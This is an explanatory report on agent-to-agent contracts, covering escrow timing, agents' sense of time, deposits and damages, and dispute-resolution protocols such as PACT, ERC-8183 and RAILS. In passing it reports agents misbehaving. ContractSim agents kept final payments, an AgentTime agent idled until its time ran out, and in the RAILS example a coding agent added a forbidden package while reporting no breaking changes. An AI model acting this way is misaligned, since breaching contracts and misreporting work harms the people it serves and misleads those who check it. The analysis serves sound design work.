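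For agents with different principals, the model's biggest weakness is its assumption that an agent that leaves the contract will pay the fee for leaving. If a seller's agent has received 1,000 dollars in advance and is willing to ignore its duty to deliver, it can just as easily refuse to pay the 200 dollars for leaving.

### Timers for money held until delivery

If a third party or program holds the money from the start, neither agent has to trust the other to send it later. The timers then have to match how long the work takes. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) sets out a detailed design for purchases that take time to fulfil. It is a draft from XDC AI, the company that would operate the service, and it contains no measurements from a working system.

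The seller's system first reserves the goods or a time slot, and the seller's side issues a signed offer that fixes every deadline. The buyer's agent then authorises the payment, which moves the money into an escrow program on a blockchain. Once the seller's system has committed to the order, for example by shipping the goods, the operator captures the payment, which releases the money to the seller. If the seller can't perform, the operator voids the payment and the buyer gets a full refund. If the operator does nothing, anyone can send the money back to the buyer after the escrow expires, and nobody can block this.

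The seller's system and the escrow run on separate clocks. A seller that shipped at 16:59 could lose both the goods and the money if the escrow expired at 17:00, before the payment went through. The design prevents this with an earlier deadline for committing to the order:

t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

Here t_issue is the latest time the seller's system may commit, t_h is when the escrow expires, and t_e is when the seller's reservation lapses. M is the time needed to send the payment and make it final on the blockchain, with an allowance, δ, for clocks that disagree. In the planned deployment, M is under five minutes and δ is 30 seconds. If the reservation lapses at 17:00, the escrow must expire by 16:59:30, and the seller must commit by about 16:54:30.

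If the payment arrives too late because the operator was slower than planned, the buyer keeps its refund and the operator owes the seller the money. The seller then depends on the operator being able to pay.

How long a buyer has to challenge a payment depends on the purchase. The suggested window is 24 hours for shipped orders and booked appointments, and 72 hours for custom orders and on-site services, where often only the seller can confirm that it did the work. In both cases the buyer disputes the payment after the seller has received it. The escrow normally accepts refunds for 30 days, or for the seller's own cancellation period if that is longer. Any legal right to a refund continues after that, but the buyer has to pursue it outside the system.

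Freelance work is the closest match to the dataset deal, but the timers don't fit it well. The escrow pays only when the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules on it, yet the design derives t_e from the delivery deadline. Taken literally, this would let the buyer recover its money before the file was due. A buyer that received the dataset at 16:50 on Friday could wait ten minutes and have both the file and its 1,000 dollars. The rule ensures that the seller never commits while the buyer can take back the money, but for freelance work "committing" means the buyer's acceptance, and by then the seller has already spent its 700 dollars.

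The parties could fix this by setting t_e after the last inspection and any ruling, which for the dataset means Tuesday at the earliest. The four-stage version would also need four separate payments, since the draft doesn't yet allow the operator to capture part of a payment.

### Whether agents can tell the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to work out the time from a tool, timestamps or other clues in its context. Experiments in 2026 suggest that many agents can find out the time but don't always act on it.

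In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents four to six minutes to agree on the terms of a job. The agents had no clock, and each message used up time as if spoken aloud. When the researchers told GPT-5.1-chat-latest the limit only at the start, 12 of 300 negotiations ended in a deal. When they added the remaining time to every message, 97 did, although the offers were no more generous. The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so it was evidently able to negotiate.

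The way the researchers presented the time had a large effect. A plain reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown. Telling the model to keep track of the time on its own raised the deal rate from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but slightly reduced it for GPT-5-mini. These models are now fairly old, and some rarely reached a deal under either condition, so the test provides little evidence about their sense of time.

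In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested much newer models on 222 tasks, including programming, web research and document editing. They asked each agent to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and measured how long it worked. Separately, they asked the agents to predict how long each task would take with no time limit.

| Model | Within 5% of the requested time | Too early | Too late | Predictions that were too high |
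| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 63% |

The agents had to work for the full period instead of finishing before it ended, so this isn't quite a test of meeting deadlines. A seller's agent that finishes early has done nothing wrong, so the late runs are more relevant, although an instruction to work for "a full" hour encourages a small overrun. Most of Astra's late runs were on the shortest requests, where the typical overrun was about 15 per cent. Fable 5.1 ran over on 79 per cent of the shortest requests, and its median time was 1.8 times the requested time.

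A seller's agent also has to promise a delivery date before it starts. The agents usually overestimated how long they would need, so they would have met most deadlines based on their predictions, though the buyer's money would have been locked up for longer. About a third of Astra's and Fable 5.1's predictions were not overestimates, so a prudent seller would still add a margin.

The results are more worrying for contracts that pay by the hour. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish the work and then slept until the time was up, which wouldn't matter to a buyer paying for a delivered file.

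An agent may also have to act on a deadline days after it last acted. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with appointments in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* In one case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. Many agents advised the user to prepare for the check-up. The researchers analysed 346 replies from four models that showed their reasoning and had either looked up the date or been given it. In 116 of these replies, the model wrote in its reasoning that the appointment had passed but answered as if it were still to come.

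Two models produced 111 of those 116 replies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, while the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in two-thirds of its replies, so better models may solve the problem. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and another model judged the answers. Still, a buyer's agent could make the same mistake with an inspection window if it noted on Monday that the window had closed on Saturday, then started testing the file anyway.

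When the researchers stated that the date had passed, instead of leaving the model to compare two dates, the error disappeared in all five models they tested. A contract system can likewise calculate which deadlines have passed and tell the agent.

It should also tell the agent what happened before the deadline. After learning that the appointment date had passed, models used words associated with completion in 54 per cent of replies, although nothing showed whether the user had attended. That count includes some hedged wording. A buyer's agent that reasons this way about a delivery date might assume that the file has arrived and release the payment.

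## Damages, deposits, escrow and reputation as remedies for breach

If the file hasn't arrived by Friday's deadline, the buyer knows that the seller is in breach. The remedy determines what the seller loses and how much of that goes to the buyer. Some remedies punish the seller without helping the buyer, while others compensate the buyer but are too small to deter the seller from breaching.

### Six remedies for a missing dataset

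Suppose the buyer has paid 1,000 dollars in advance and the seller delivers nothing. With no remedy, the seller keeps the buyer's 1,000 dollars.

| Remedy | What happens | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | The seller returns the price | 0 | 0 |
| Expectation damages | The seller pays the 1,400 dollars that the file was worth to the buyer | +400 | −400 |
| Agreed damages | The seller pays a sum fixed in the contract, here 1,200 dollars | +200 | −200 |
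| Specific performance | A court makes the seller deliver | +400 | +300 |
| Forfeited deposit | The seller returns the price and loses a 273-dollar deposit to the buyer | +273 | −273 |
| Loss of reputation | Other buyers stay away, which costs the seller 500 dollars in future profit | −1,000 | +500 |

The usual remedy in English and American courts is expectation damages, which aim to leave the injured side as well off as performance would have. The buyer therefore has to prove what the file was worth to it. Agreed (liquidated) damages avoid that argument because the parties fix the sum when they sign. Courts rarely order specific performance when money can buy a substitute, as it can here because many firms clean data.

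Escrow makes the refund reliable, because whoever holds the buyer's 1,000 dollars can return the money without the seller's help. A deposit makes damages reliable in the same way, because they can be paid from money the seller has already put up. Reputation penalizes the seller without anyone having to collect money, but this buyer gets nothing from it.

### The case for letting a seller breach and pay

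The theory of efficient breach is an economic defence of expectation damages. In its simplest version, the theory is that these damages give a party a reason to perform only when performance makes people better off overall. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, calls it the most widely known, and widely criticised, economic claim about contract law.

Suppose the seller opens the source files and finds that cleaning them will cost 1,600 dollars instead of 700. The finished file is worth only 1,400, so delivering it would waste 200. The seller loses 600 dollars if it delivers and 400 if it pays damages, so it pays damages, and the buyer still gets its gain of 400. If the work costs 1,200 instead, the seller loses only 200 dollars by delivering, so it delivers. If it owed only a refund, it would return the 1,000 dollars and break even instead of delivering, even though the file is worth more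 than the work costs.

Kraus's *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* describes this reasoning as the classic economic justification for expectation damages. The justification depends on the injured party receiving full compensation at little cost. If only half of injured buyers collect, a default costs the seller 700 dollars on average. The honest work costs the same, so the seller has no financial reason to do it even when nothing has gone wrong. A buyer that spends 600 dollars on lawyers to recover 1,400 is still 200 dollars worse off than if it had never signed. Many buyers in that position won't sue, which makes default even cheaper.

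The efficient result may not require a breach. If a seller had a strict duty to deliver work that would cost it 1,600 dollars, it could offer the buyer 1,500 dollars to release it from that duty, and both would be better off. Agents that can negotiate with little time and effort should find such bargains more often than people do, although renegotiation also creates opportunities for hold-up. The parties could also reach the efficient result by agreeing on an exit price in advance.

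The theory does not justify keeping the last payment, as some agents in ContractSim did, because they paid no compensation and their breach only moved money from one party to the other.

### How much the seller must stand to lose

Now suppose the buyer's 1,000 dollars are in escrow and a verifier decides whether the seller gets them. A seller that cheats by doing none of the work saves 700 dollars. Let *p* be the chance that the verifier catches a breach, *f* the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest delivery, and *L* what the seller loses after an adverse finding, including the unpaid price. On average, the seller ends with:

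- 1,000 − 700 − *fL* if it does the work
- 1,000 − *pL* if it cheats

Honest work pays at least as well as breach when (*p* − *f*)*L* ≥ 700. For any other breach, the threshold is the amount that breach would save.

If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05, *L* must be at least 700/0.75, or about 933 dollars. Losing the 1,000-dollar price is enough, so the seller needs no deposit. If *p* falls to 0.6, *L* must be at least about 1,273 dollars, and the seller has to deposit about 273 dollars.

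| Chance of catching a breach (*f* = 0.05) | Loss needed | Deposit on top of the price | Honest seller's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 933 | None | 250 |
| 0.6 | 1,273 | 273 | 236 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 4,667 | 3,667 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 14,000 | 13,000 | −400 |
| 0.05 | No amount works | – | – |

In the last row, the verifier rejects honest and dishonest sellers equally often, so a larger deposit raises the expected loss of both by the same amount. This can easily happen for one kind of breach even when the verifier is good at catching others. The accuracy test in the dataset deal, for example, can't detect guessed values, so a file full of guesses is no more likely to fail than an honest one. No deposit will stop the seller from guessing in that case.

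The last column shows that deposits can fail well before that point. Each wrongful rejection costs an honest seller *L*, or an average of *fL* per job. The seller earns 300 dollars per job before this cost, so it will take part only if *L* is at most 300/*f*. But *L* must also be at least 700/(*p* − *f*) to deter cheating. Both conditions can hold only if *f* is at most 0.3 times *p*. The 0.3 is the seller's profit as a share of the price, so a seller with thin margins needs a much more accurate verifier. If the verifier catches 60 per cent of breaches but rejects 20 per cent of honest files, no deposit can both deter cheating and keep honest sellers in the market at this price.

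Small breaches are easier to deter. Leaving personal data in the file saves the seller only 150 dollars, so the threat of losing the 1,000-dollar price is enough to deter this if the verifier would catch it at least 20 per cent of the time. But losing the full price over one stray phone number is harsh, and a seller might reasonably prefer a scale of smaller deductions.

The calculation assumes that the seller's agent cares about average outcomes and can roughly estimate *p* and *f*. It is also less useful for agents that fail by accident. Most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a supplier in ContractSim were planning failures, which a deposit would not have directly deterred. A deposit would still have compensated the customer and given the principal a reason to use a more competent agent.

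### False complaints

A buyer can profit from a wrongful rejection at the seller's expense. The buyer may keep a file worth 1,400 dollars and get its 1,000 dollars back, plus the 273-dollar deposit if the contract awards it to the buyer. An agent loyal to the buyer therefore has a reason to complain about good work.

If a false complaint succeeds one time in ten, it earns the buyer about 127 dollars on average, so the buyer should forfeit at least 141 dollars whenever a complaint fails. Without such a penalty, buyers lose nothing by filing false complaints, and *f* rises as more of them do so.

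The sanction can also discourage honest complaints. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) present Recourse, a system in which an agent's operator posts a deposit to pay for damage the agent causes, such as deleting the wrong database rows. Anyone can challenge a claim by staking money. A challenger who is right wins the claimant's stake, and one who is wrong loses their own. They work out how confident a challenger has to be for a challenge to pay. If the two stakes are equal and checking costs almost nothing, the challenger needs a better than even chance of winning. If the challenger's stake is a quarter of the claimant's, anything above a 20 per cent chance is enough, but frivolous challenges become cheaper too.

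It also matters whether anyone bothers to challenge. In their simulation, uncompensated losses were about five times higher when nobody disputed inflated claims.

Another way to discourage false complaints is to give the forfeited deposit to someone other than the buyer. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, splits forfeited stakes equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. In the dataset deal, this would remove the buyer's chance of winning 273 dollars, but a buyer with a genuine complaint would get back only the price it paid, with no compensation for the 400-dollar gain it had expected.

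### Why courts may refuse the sum that deterrence needs

A seller that is less likely to be caught breaching must face a larger loss to be deterred. Contract law can prevent the parties from setting that loss high enough, because English and American courts enforce agreed damages but not penalties. American courts ask whether the sum was reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance. Judges in many civil-law countries can reduce an excessive sum instead of striking it out.

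In the dataset deal, a buyer that gets its price back is still 400 dollars short of what it expected. A deposit of up to 400 dollars therefore does no more than compensate the buyer, so the 273 dollars needed at *p* = 0.6 should be enforceable. Below *p* = 0.55, the necessary deposit exceeds 400 dollars, and the buyer has to argue that the excess is a reasonable response to breaches that go undetected. An English court might accept this argument, since the 2015 ruling upheld an 85-pound charge for overstaying in a car park even though the overstay had cost the operator nothing directly. An American court that looks only at the harm probably wouldn't accept it.

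When a program holds the deposit, it transfers the money first, and a seller who wants to rely on the penalty rule has to sue to get it back. Few sellers would sue over 1,000 dollars. This makes the program a more dependable deterrent than an agreed-damages clause, but it also makes an unfair penalty harder to undo.

### Sellers without money, and money that sits idle

A judgment for 1,400 dollars is worthless against a seller with no assets. *The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from this problem and argues that, because nobody can sue an agent, a program on a blockchain should serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. Such a program can pay out only funds already locked in it. If it holds only the price, it can refund the buyer but cannot pay damages. The claim that breach has no consequences is also doubtful, because the buyer may be able to sue the agent's principal.

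Taking a deposit before any dispute solves the problem of sellers that have no money to pay damages. For one job, locking up 273 dollars for eight days costs only about 60 cents if capital costs 10 per cent a year. But a seller that runs a hundred such jobs at once needs 27,300 dollars in deposits, or 366,700 if the verifier catches only one breach in five. Large sellers can find such sums more easily than small or new ones, so a market that relies heavily on deposits will tend to exclude otherwise good sellers that have little capital.

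A deposit can be something other than cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could stake computing time or their public audit record, or could forfeit an escrowed reward plus a penalty that depends on how serious the violation was. It leaves the detailed design to later work. Losing computing time would hurt the seller, but would help the buyer only if somebody could turn the forfeited time into money. The escrow holds only the reward, so collecting the penalty still requires a deposit or a seller that can pay.

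The useful size of a deposit also depends on its purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues varied the deposit in a simulation of database accidents, in which each payout had a maximum. A deposit of half that maximum left 6,260 units of harm uncompensated. A deposit equal to the maximum left 4,760, and larger deposits left just as much because the maximum still capped each payout. As the deposit grew, the share of the locked money in use fell from 67 to 3 per cent. A deposit above the maximum payout therefore added nothing to the compensation for a single accident, though the simulation didn't test whether it would make operators more careful.

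One deposit can also cover several jobs, as long as too many don't fail at once. In the same simulation, a deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Agents may be especially prone to simultaneous failures, since a faulty model update affects every copy on the same day.

Overall, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that could only block actions and undo damage. Part of this reduction came from allowing fewer risky actions. In one set of runs, payouts accounted for 1,198 units of a 2,530-unit reduction, and actions the system never carried out accounted for the rest. An ordinary escrow company following the same rules would have achieved the same reduction. The blockchain version only changes who has to be trusted with the money. Neither version covers leaked data or damaged reputations, because nobody can put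 a credible limit on those losses in advance.

### Reputation and new names

Reputation adds to *L* without locking up any money. If a seller's reputation will bring it 500 dollars in future profit, and a breach destroys it, *L* rises by 500 dollars, which is more than enough to replace the 273-dollar deposit in the dataset deal at *p* = 0.6.

But the seller can start again under a new name, so a bad record costs it no more than the price of a new identity that buyers trust as much as they trusted the old one. If a new identity costs 5 dollars and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, reputation adds only 5 dollars to *L*. Buyers can make starting again more expensive by demanding a full deposit from newcomers and reducing it as they build up a record. Honest newcomers must then post the full deposit too, because dishonest sellers can return under new names.

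A reputation deters a breach only if it is worth more to the seller than the breach. A seller that has built a reputation worth 500 dollars on small jobs can still profit by cheating on a job where that saves 5,000 dollars, even if it loses the whole reputation. Deposits and escrow should therefore grow with the size of the job, however good the seller's record is.

A seller can also falsify its record by setting up a second agent to hire it and leave a glowing review. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, an escrow standard described below, a developer warns that fake identities can manipulate a common blockchain rating system, and proposes calculating reputation from completed payments and forfeited deposits instead. These are harder to fake than reviews, but a seller that pays itself 1,000 dollars gets the money back and loses only the fees, so repeated payments between the same few accounts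 should count for very little.

Checking customers' identities would make it harder for sellers to build a reputation on invented customers. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, one blockchain lets a job require that its client and evaluator be verified humans. A seller could still pay real people for good reviews.

### PACT and liability down a chain of subcontracts

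*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) combines most of these remedies in one contract format. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. Sharma has software that checks contracts against the format, but knows of no buyers and sellers using the format yet.

Both sides sign a contract that states the seller's deposit and the most the seller can owe. A "facilitator" then separately holds the buyer's payment, the seller's deposit and a fund for verification. An independent verifier runs the agreed tests. If the work passes, the facilitator releases the payment but keeps the deposit until the challenge period ends.

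The facilitator must refuse any contract whose deposit is too small. With price *P*, deposit *B*, and *E* for any money released before the verdict, the rule is:

*B* ≥ *P*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*

Here *q* is the chance that someone detects a breach, proves it and gets a ruling in time. For the dataset deal, with *q* = 0.6 and nothing paid early, the rule requires a deposit of 667 dollars, more than twice the 273 calculated above. The facilitator can't see that the work costs the seller 700 dollars, so the rule allows for a cost as high as the price. With this deposit, a seller who cheats keeps 1,000 dollars four times in ten and loses 667 six times in ten, so cheating earns nothing on average.

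Sharma shows that a conventional deposit of 10 per cent is a weak deterrent. An 18-dollar deposit on a price of 180 dollars deters breach only if *q*, the share of breaches detected, is at least 91 per cent. If half of all breaches go undetected, the deposit has to equal the price. Paying early requires a larger deposit, because the facilitator can no longer return that money from escrow. If the buyer of the dataset pays 250 dollars in advance, the seller's deposit has to rise by 250. The safest course is to check every delivery before releasing any payment, and the draft makes this the default.

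If the work fails, the facilitator pays people in a fixed order:

1. The buyer gets back whatever is left of the price in escrow.
2. A successful challenger recovers its costs from the checking fund.
3. The buyer recovers money already released, or up to the full price, from the seller's deposit.
4. The challenger gets a reward from what remains of the deposit.
5. The rest goes to an outside account, unless the contract gives it to the buyer.

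An earlier draft rewarded the challenger and sent the rest of the deposit to an outside account, so a cheated buyer recovered nothing from it. The new order of payments is a clear improvement, but it is closer to a refund than to expectation damages. By default, Sharma doesn't give the buyer the last payment, to avoid rewarding it beyond its loss and encouraging false complaints. In the dataset deal, however, the first 400 dollars of that payment would only replace the buyer's lost gain. The buyer should ask for that 400 dollars in the contract and, in return, accept a deposit on its own complaints. The draft allows a facilitator to require such a deposit but doesn't make it mandatory.

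A cheating seller can also bribe whoever finds the fraud. With a 667-dollar deposit and the 1,000-dollar price still in escrow, it has 1,667 dollars at stake and would pay almost that much for silence. A reward large enough to match the bribe would use up the money meant for the buyer. Sharma's partial solution is to pay the full reward to everyone who finds the fraud independently, so that the seller has to bribe all of them, and to let the buyer bring a challenge too. The seller can still buy silence if only one outsider finds the fraud.

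The draft's rules for subcontracts matter because agents can easily hire other agents. Suppose the seller's agent hires a subcontractor to look up the missing values for 350 dollars, with a 50-dollar deposit. If the subcontractor fails, the seller gets back its 350 dollars and can claim against the deposit, but it still owes the buyer everything it owed before. If subcontracting reduced what the seller owed, a seller could pass the job to a company it owns that has almost no assets, let that company fail and offer the buyer only the 50 dollars.

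The facilitator also checks that the buyer in the subcontract is the seller in the main contract. Otherwise, anyone could attach a failed job to a competitor's contract and make the competitor lose its deposit. The seller's deposit stays locked until every subcontract is settled, so subcontracts have to finish early. If the dataset is due on Friday at 17:00 with 72 hours for challenges, a subcontract with the same 72 hours and up to a day for disputes must be due before Thursday at 17:00.

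In PACT, the facilitator signs a record of each outcome that names the buyer and the seller. The earlier draft required the seller's signature instead, so a seller could block an unfavorable record by refusing to sign. The remaining weakness is that the facilitator could keep all the money. Sharma points out that the signed records would make such a theft easy to prove but wouldn't prevent it.

### ERC-8183, escrow with a single judge

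*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a much simpler arrangement. The buyer creates a job, names an evaluator and an expiry time, and puts the payment in escrow. The seller submits a reference to the finished work. If the evaluator approves the work, a program on the blockchain pays the seller. If the evaluator rejects it or doesn't decide before the job expires, the buyer gets a full refund.

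The standard requires no deposit from the seller, so *L* is the 1,000-dollar price. By the earlier calculation, the prospect of losing that amount deters a seller from doing nothing if *p* is at least 0.7 higher than *f*. With *f* at 0.05, the evaluator has to catch at least three-quarters of breaches. The arrangement therefore suits work that is easy to check, and work whose cost is small compared with its price.

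It protects the seller much less. The evaluator's decision is final, and a wrongful rejection costs neither the evaluator nor the buyer anything. The buyer can also be the evaluator, so a selfish buyer's agent could take the 1,400-dollar file, reject it and recover its 1,000 dollars. The seller would then be no better off than if it had delivered first and hoped for payment. If a separate evaluator never responds, the buyer still gets the refund. A seller's agent should therefore refuse any job in which the buyer is the evaluator, unless something else makes the buyer trustworthy.

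The sample code also gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work, which lowers *p*, because it lets the evaluator collect a percentage of the price for approving work but nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee for any decision would avoid this.

Crapis and colleagues kept the standard small on purpose, and it lets extra programs, called hooks, run before or after most steps. The developer in the forum discussion proposed using hooks to add seller deposits and a panel of three reviewers. Refunds after expiry bypass the hooks so that a faulty hook can't trap the buyer's money.

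### When the payment protocol itself fails

All of these remedies assume that the payment system keeps track of who has paid for what. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four protocols do this. x402 and MPP build payment into ordinary web requests, ACP manages checkouts, and AP2 uses signed records of what a user has authorised. The paper models each protocol's rules and uses a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of events that break a stated requirement, such as one payment for one delivery. The search includes attackers who can delay, copy or alter messages.

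Of the 86 cases examined, 46 covered known problems or tested the method, and 40 revealed problems that nobody had documented. Typically, each step followed the protocol's rules, but the steps together produced the wrong result. In one case, a seller accepted a valid promise of payment and delivered, but the buyer withdrew the money before the seller could collect it. In another, a buyer paid, the delivery failed, and a retry made the buyer pay again.

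The 40 findings show what the modelled rules permit. Real software may add checks, so a finding does not prove that an attack would work on a live system. All 13 of the new x402 findings could be reproduced in Coinbase's implementation. Only 5 could be reproduced in the other two implementations tested, which blocked 2 and lacked the features needed for the remaining 6.

A technical fault can look like a breach of contract between two agents. A buyer that has paid and received nothing may claim the seller's deposit, even though the seller's system shows no payment for that order. The buyer may also pay twice when it requests the file again. Double payment can be prevented by recording that the buyer is owed a delivery as soon as the first payment is accepted. The buyer can then repeat the request without paying again, and the seller can't treat it as a new order.

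## Proving performance and deciding disputes

Escrow, deposits and damages depend on somebody deciding whether the seller performed. An escrow program that holds the buyer's 1,000 dollars will act on that decision even if it is wrong. The deposit calculations were based on assumptions about how often a verifier catches a breach or rejects honest work, but those rates depend on what the contract requires the verifier to check and what evidence the verifier can see.

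### Four ways to check a delivery

A program can check some terms of the dataset deal exactly, but others need a sample, a record kept by an outsider, or somebody's judgement.

| Method | Terms in the dataset deal | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Twelve named columns, no shared customer numbers, no phone numbers that the agreed program detects | The two sides test different copies of the file |
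| Sampling | At most 2 errors in 100 records, real page references for the values the seller filled in | The sample is unlucky, or the seller knows in advance which records it contains |
| Outside records | Delivery by Friday at 17:00, payment for database lookups | The record keeper makes a mistake or favours one side |
| Judgement | Whether a phone number spelled out in words counts as personal data | Reasonable people disagree |

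Disputes about computation are easy to settle. If the buyer's agent claims that two records share a customer number, anyone with the file can rerun the test in seconds, as long as both sides recorded the hash of the delivered file.

A seller that knows the exact test can tailor its work to pass without meeting the standard, so the buyer may want to hide some test cases. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, discussed below, treats hidden tests as one source of evidence and suggests adding audits or other checks when the tests are incomplete. The buyer could put a hash of the hidden cases in the contract so it can't change them undetected after seeing the seller's file. The contract should still state the standard, or the seller could fail a duty it never accepted.

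When work is checked by sampling, the seller should commit to a final file before anyone chooses the records, and neither side should control the choice. A small sample will often miss rare errors. If one in ten page references is invented, checking 20 at random will find at least one invented reference about 88 per cent of the time. If one in a hundred is invented, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

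Outside records are useful because they don't rely on either party's word, but each one usually shows little. A database provider's invoice can show that the seller paid for lookups, but not that the seller's agent copied the answers correctly.

Judgement is slower and less predictable, so the parties benefit from rewriting terms so that they require less of it. The page references, for example, reduce the judgement needed about the missing values.

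### How RAILS reaches a decision

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a system for what they call clearing, which means deciding whether an agent met its obligation, who was at fault if it didn't, and which payments follow. Their company, Evolutionairy AI, is developing the system. They accept that it adds little when the buyer can cheaply test the result itself. It works in five steps:

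1. Both parties sign an "obligation object". It states the task, the prohibited actions, the acceptance criteria, the verifiers, the deadlines and the lowest grade of evidence that may support a payment.
2. The seller's agent does the work and collects evidence. Outside services can add their own records. Each item has a grade.
3. Several verifiers, which may be test programs, language models or people, examine the evidence separately. Each gives a verdict, a level of confidence and a list of the evidence it relied on.
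4. The system ignores any verdict that relied on evidence below the agreed grade. It combines the others into a "clearing decision", which states whether the agent did the work, whether it obeyed the rules, who was at fault and how large the loss was.
5. The system sends payment instructions to an escrow or payment service. They stay provisional until the appeal period ends, and become final only if the verifiers are confident enough and no serious disagreement remains.

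The grades, from weakest to strongest, would look like this in the dataset deal.

| Grade | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Self-report | The seller's agent writes that it removed every duplicate |
| Signed self-report | The agent signs that statement, so its operator can't later deny it |
| Witness statement or outside receipt | An independent tester signs a report, or a storage service confirms when the file arrived |
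| Hardware attestation | Protected hardware certifies that the agreed test program ran on the delivered file |
| Mathematical proof | A cryptographic proof shows that no two records share a customer number |

Witness statements and outside receipts are in the same row because neither ranks above the other. A witness statement records what someone saw happen, and a receipt shows that an outside system processed it.

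In the main worked example, a company hires a coding agent for 1,500 dollars to fix a bug in its payments software, and the agent's side posts a 500-dollar deposit. The contract forbids new outside software packages without approval and requires hardware-attested evidence before the fee is paid. The agent fixes the bug but adds a package, then reports that there were no breaking changes. A language model accepts the report and passes the work, but the system ignores this verdict because it was based on the agent's own report. An automatic check of the code finds the package. The agent's side receives 1,300 dollars, and the company keeps 200 to cover removing the package.

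Four of the other five verifiers, including a human engineer, also passed the work, so ignoring the language model would not have been enough to save the company. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's standard method of combining verdicts is a weighted majority, which could easily override a single failed check. A contract that uses this system should therefore specify which checks are decisive on their own.

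### What the evidence rule guarantees

The central rule of RAILS, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call soundness, is:

Emit(*S*) ⇒ cls(*B*) ⪰ φ

Here *S* is a payment instruction, *B* is the evidence behind it, cls(*B*) is the grade of that evidence, and φ is the lowest grade the parties agreed to accept. The rule means that the system never issues a significant payment instruction on evidence below the agreed grade. This follows from step four, as the two authors acknowledge. They also simulated about 1.23 million events in which attackers tried to break the rule, and none succeeded. They present this as a check that the software follows its specification, not as a discovery.

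The rule doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. Protected hardware can certify that the agreed program found no phone numbers, but the program may have missed one spelled out in words. A verifier can misread good evidence, a hardware maker can certify something false, and the parties can agree to accept evidence that is too weak for the money at stake. The rule also doesn't ensure that the deposit is large enough.

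It also relies on verifiers to report honestly what evidence they used. A verdict gets the grade of the weakest evidence the verifier lists. A verifier that relies mainly on attested test results but gives some weight to the seller's explanation loses its vote if it lists the explanation, so it has a reason to leave it out.

A strict minimum grade of evidence can also exclude useful evidence. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested cases in which only an informal, unsigned note revealed a defect. RAILS approved none of the defective work because it had no admissible evidence, but it hadn't detected the defect. The contract therefore has to specify who gets the money when the system can't reach a decision. If the money goes to the buyer, the buyer can demand a grade of evidence that the seller is unlikely to produce, and a seller that agrees may go unpaid for good work.

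### Proof that the agent did the work

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) focuses on proving what the agent did. The buyer's money goes into escrow before work begins. During the work, a tool called TLSNotary produces cryptographic receipts for the agent's exchanges with language models and online services. Protected hardware can also certify which program ran. The system combines these records into a "proof of task execution". The escrow pays the seller if the proof meets conditions fixed in advance, and refunds the buyer if it doesn't.

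In the dataset deal, this could expose the guessed values that the accuracy test misses. The receipts could show whether the seller's agent requested each missing value and what answer it got. A program could then compare those answers with the delivered file.

An agent can make every required request and still deliver a badly cleaned file, so the conditions for releasing payment have to cover the result as well as the process. TessPay's choice between payment and refund is cruder than a RAILS decision, which can treat finishing the job and breaking a rule as separate matters and deduct part of the fee. But a simple condition leaves less room for argument. Goenka and colleagues present a design without measurements, so it is unclear how often honest sellers would fail to produce a valid proof.

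### Proving what the seller offered

A dispute can also depend on what the seller promised. The two agents in the dataset deal signed a specification, but an agent that buys from an ordinary website may have only its own record of what the page displayed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much evidence such websites provide.

The websites of an airline, a resort, a subscription service and a hotel were each tested against one buyer's instructions. The instructions covered seven points, including the total price and the refund terms, and no website settled all of them. The resort included a mandatory charge in its nightly rate but didn't say whether tax was extra. The airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page but said on another that part of the fare was not refundable.

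The agent's own record, which is the weakest grade of evidence in RAILS, was the only evidence for each point that a website settled. The researchers found no offer signed by a merchant before purchase. But they stopped before checkout, so they could not see whether a signed order or confirmation message would have provided better evidence.

A larger test used fixed rules to assess 330 online stores. An automated visitor could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18 of them. At another 178 it clearly could not, usually because the tax was missing. Some agents may not even reach the terms. A separate survey of 555 sites used two automated visitors that openly identified themselves, and neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites.

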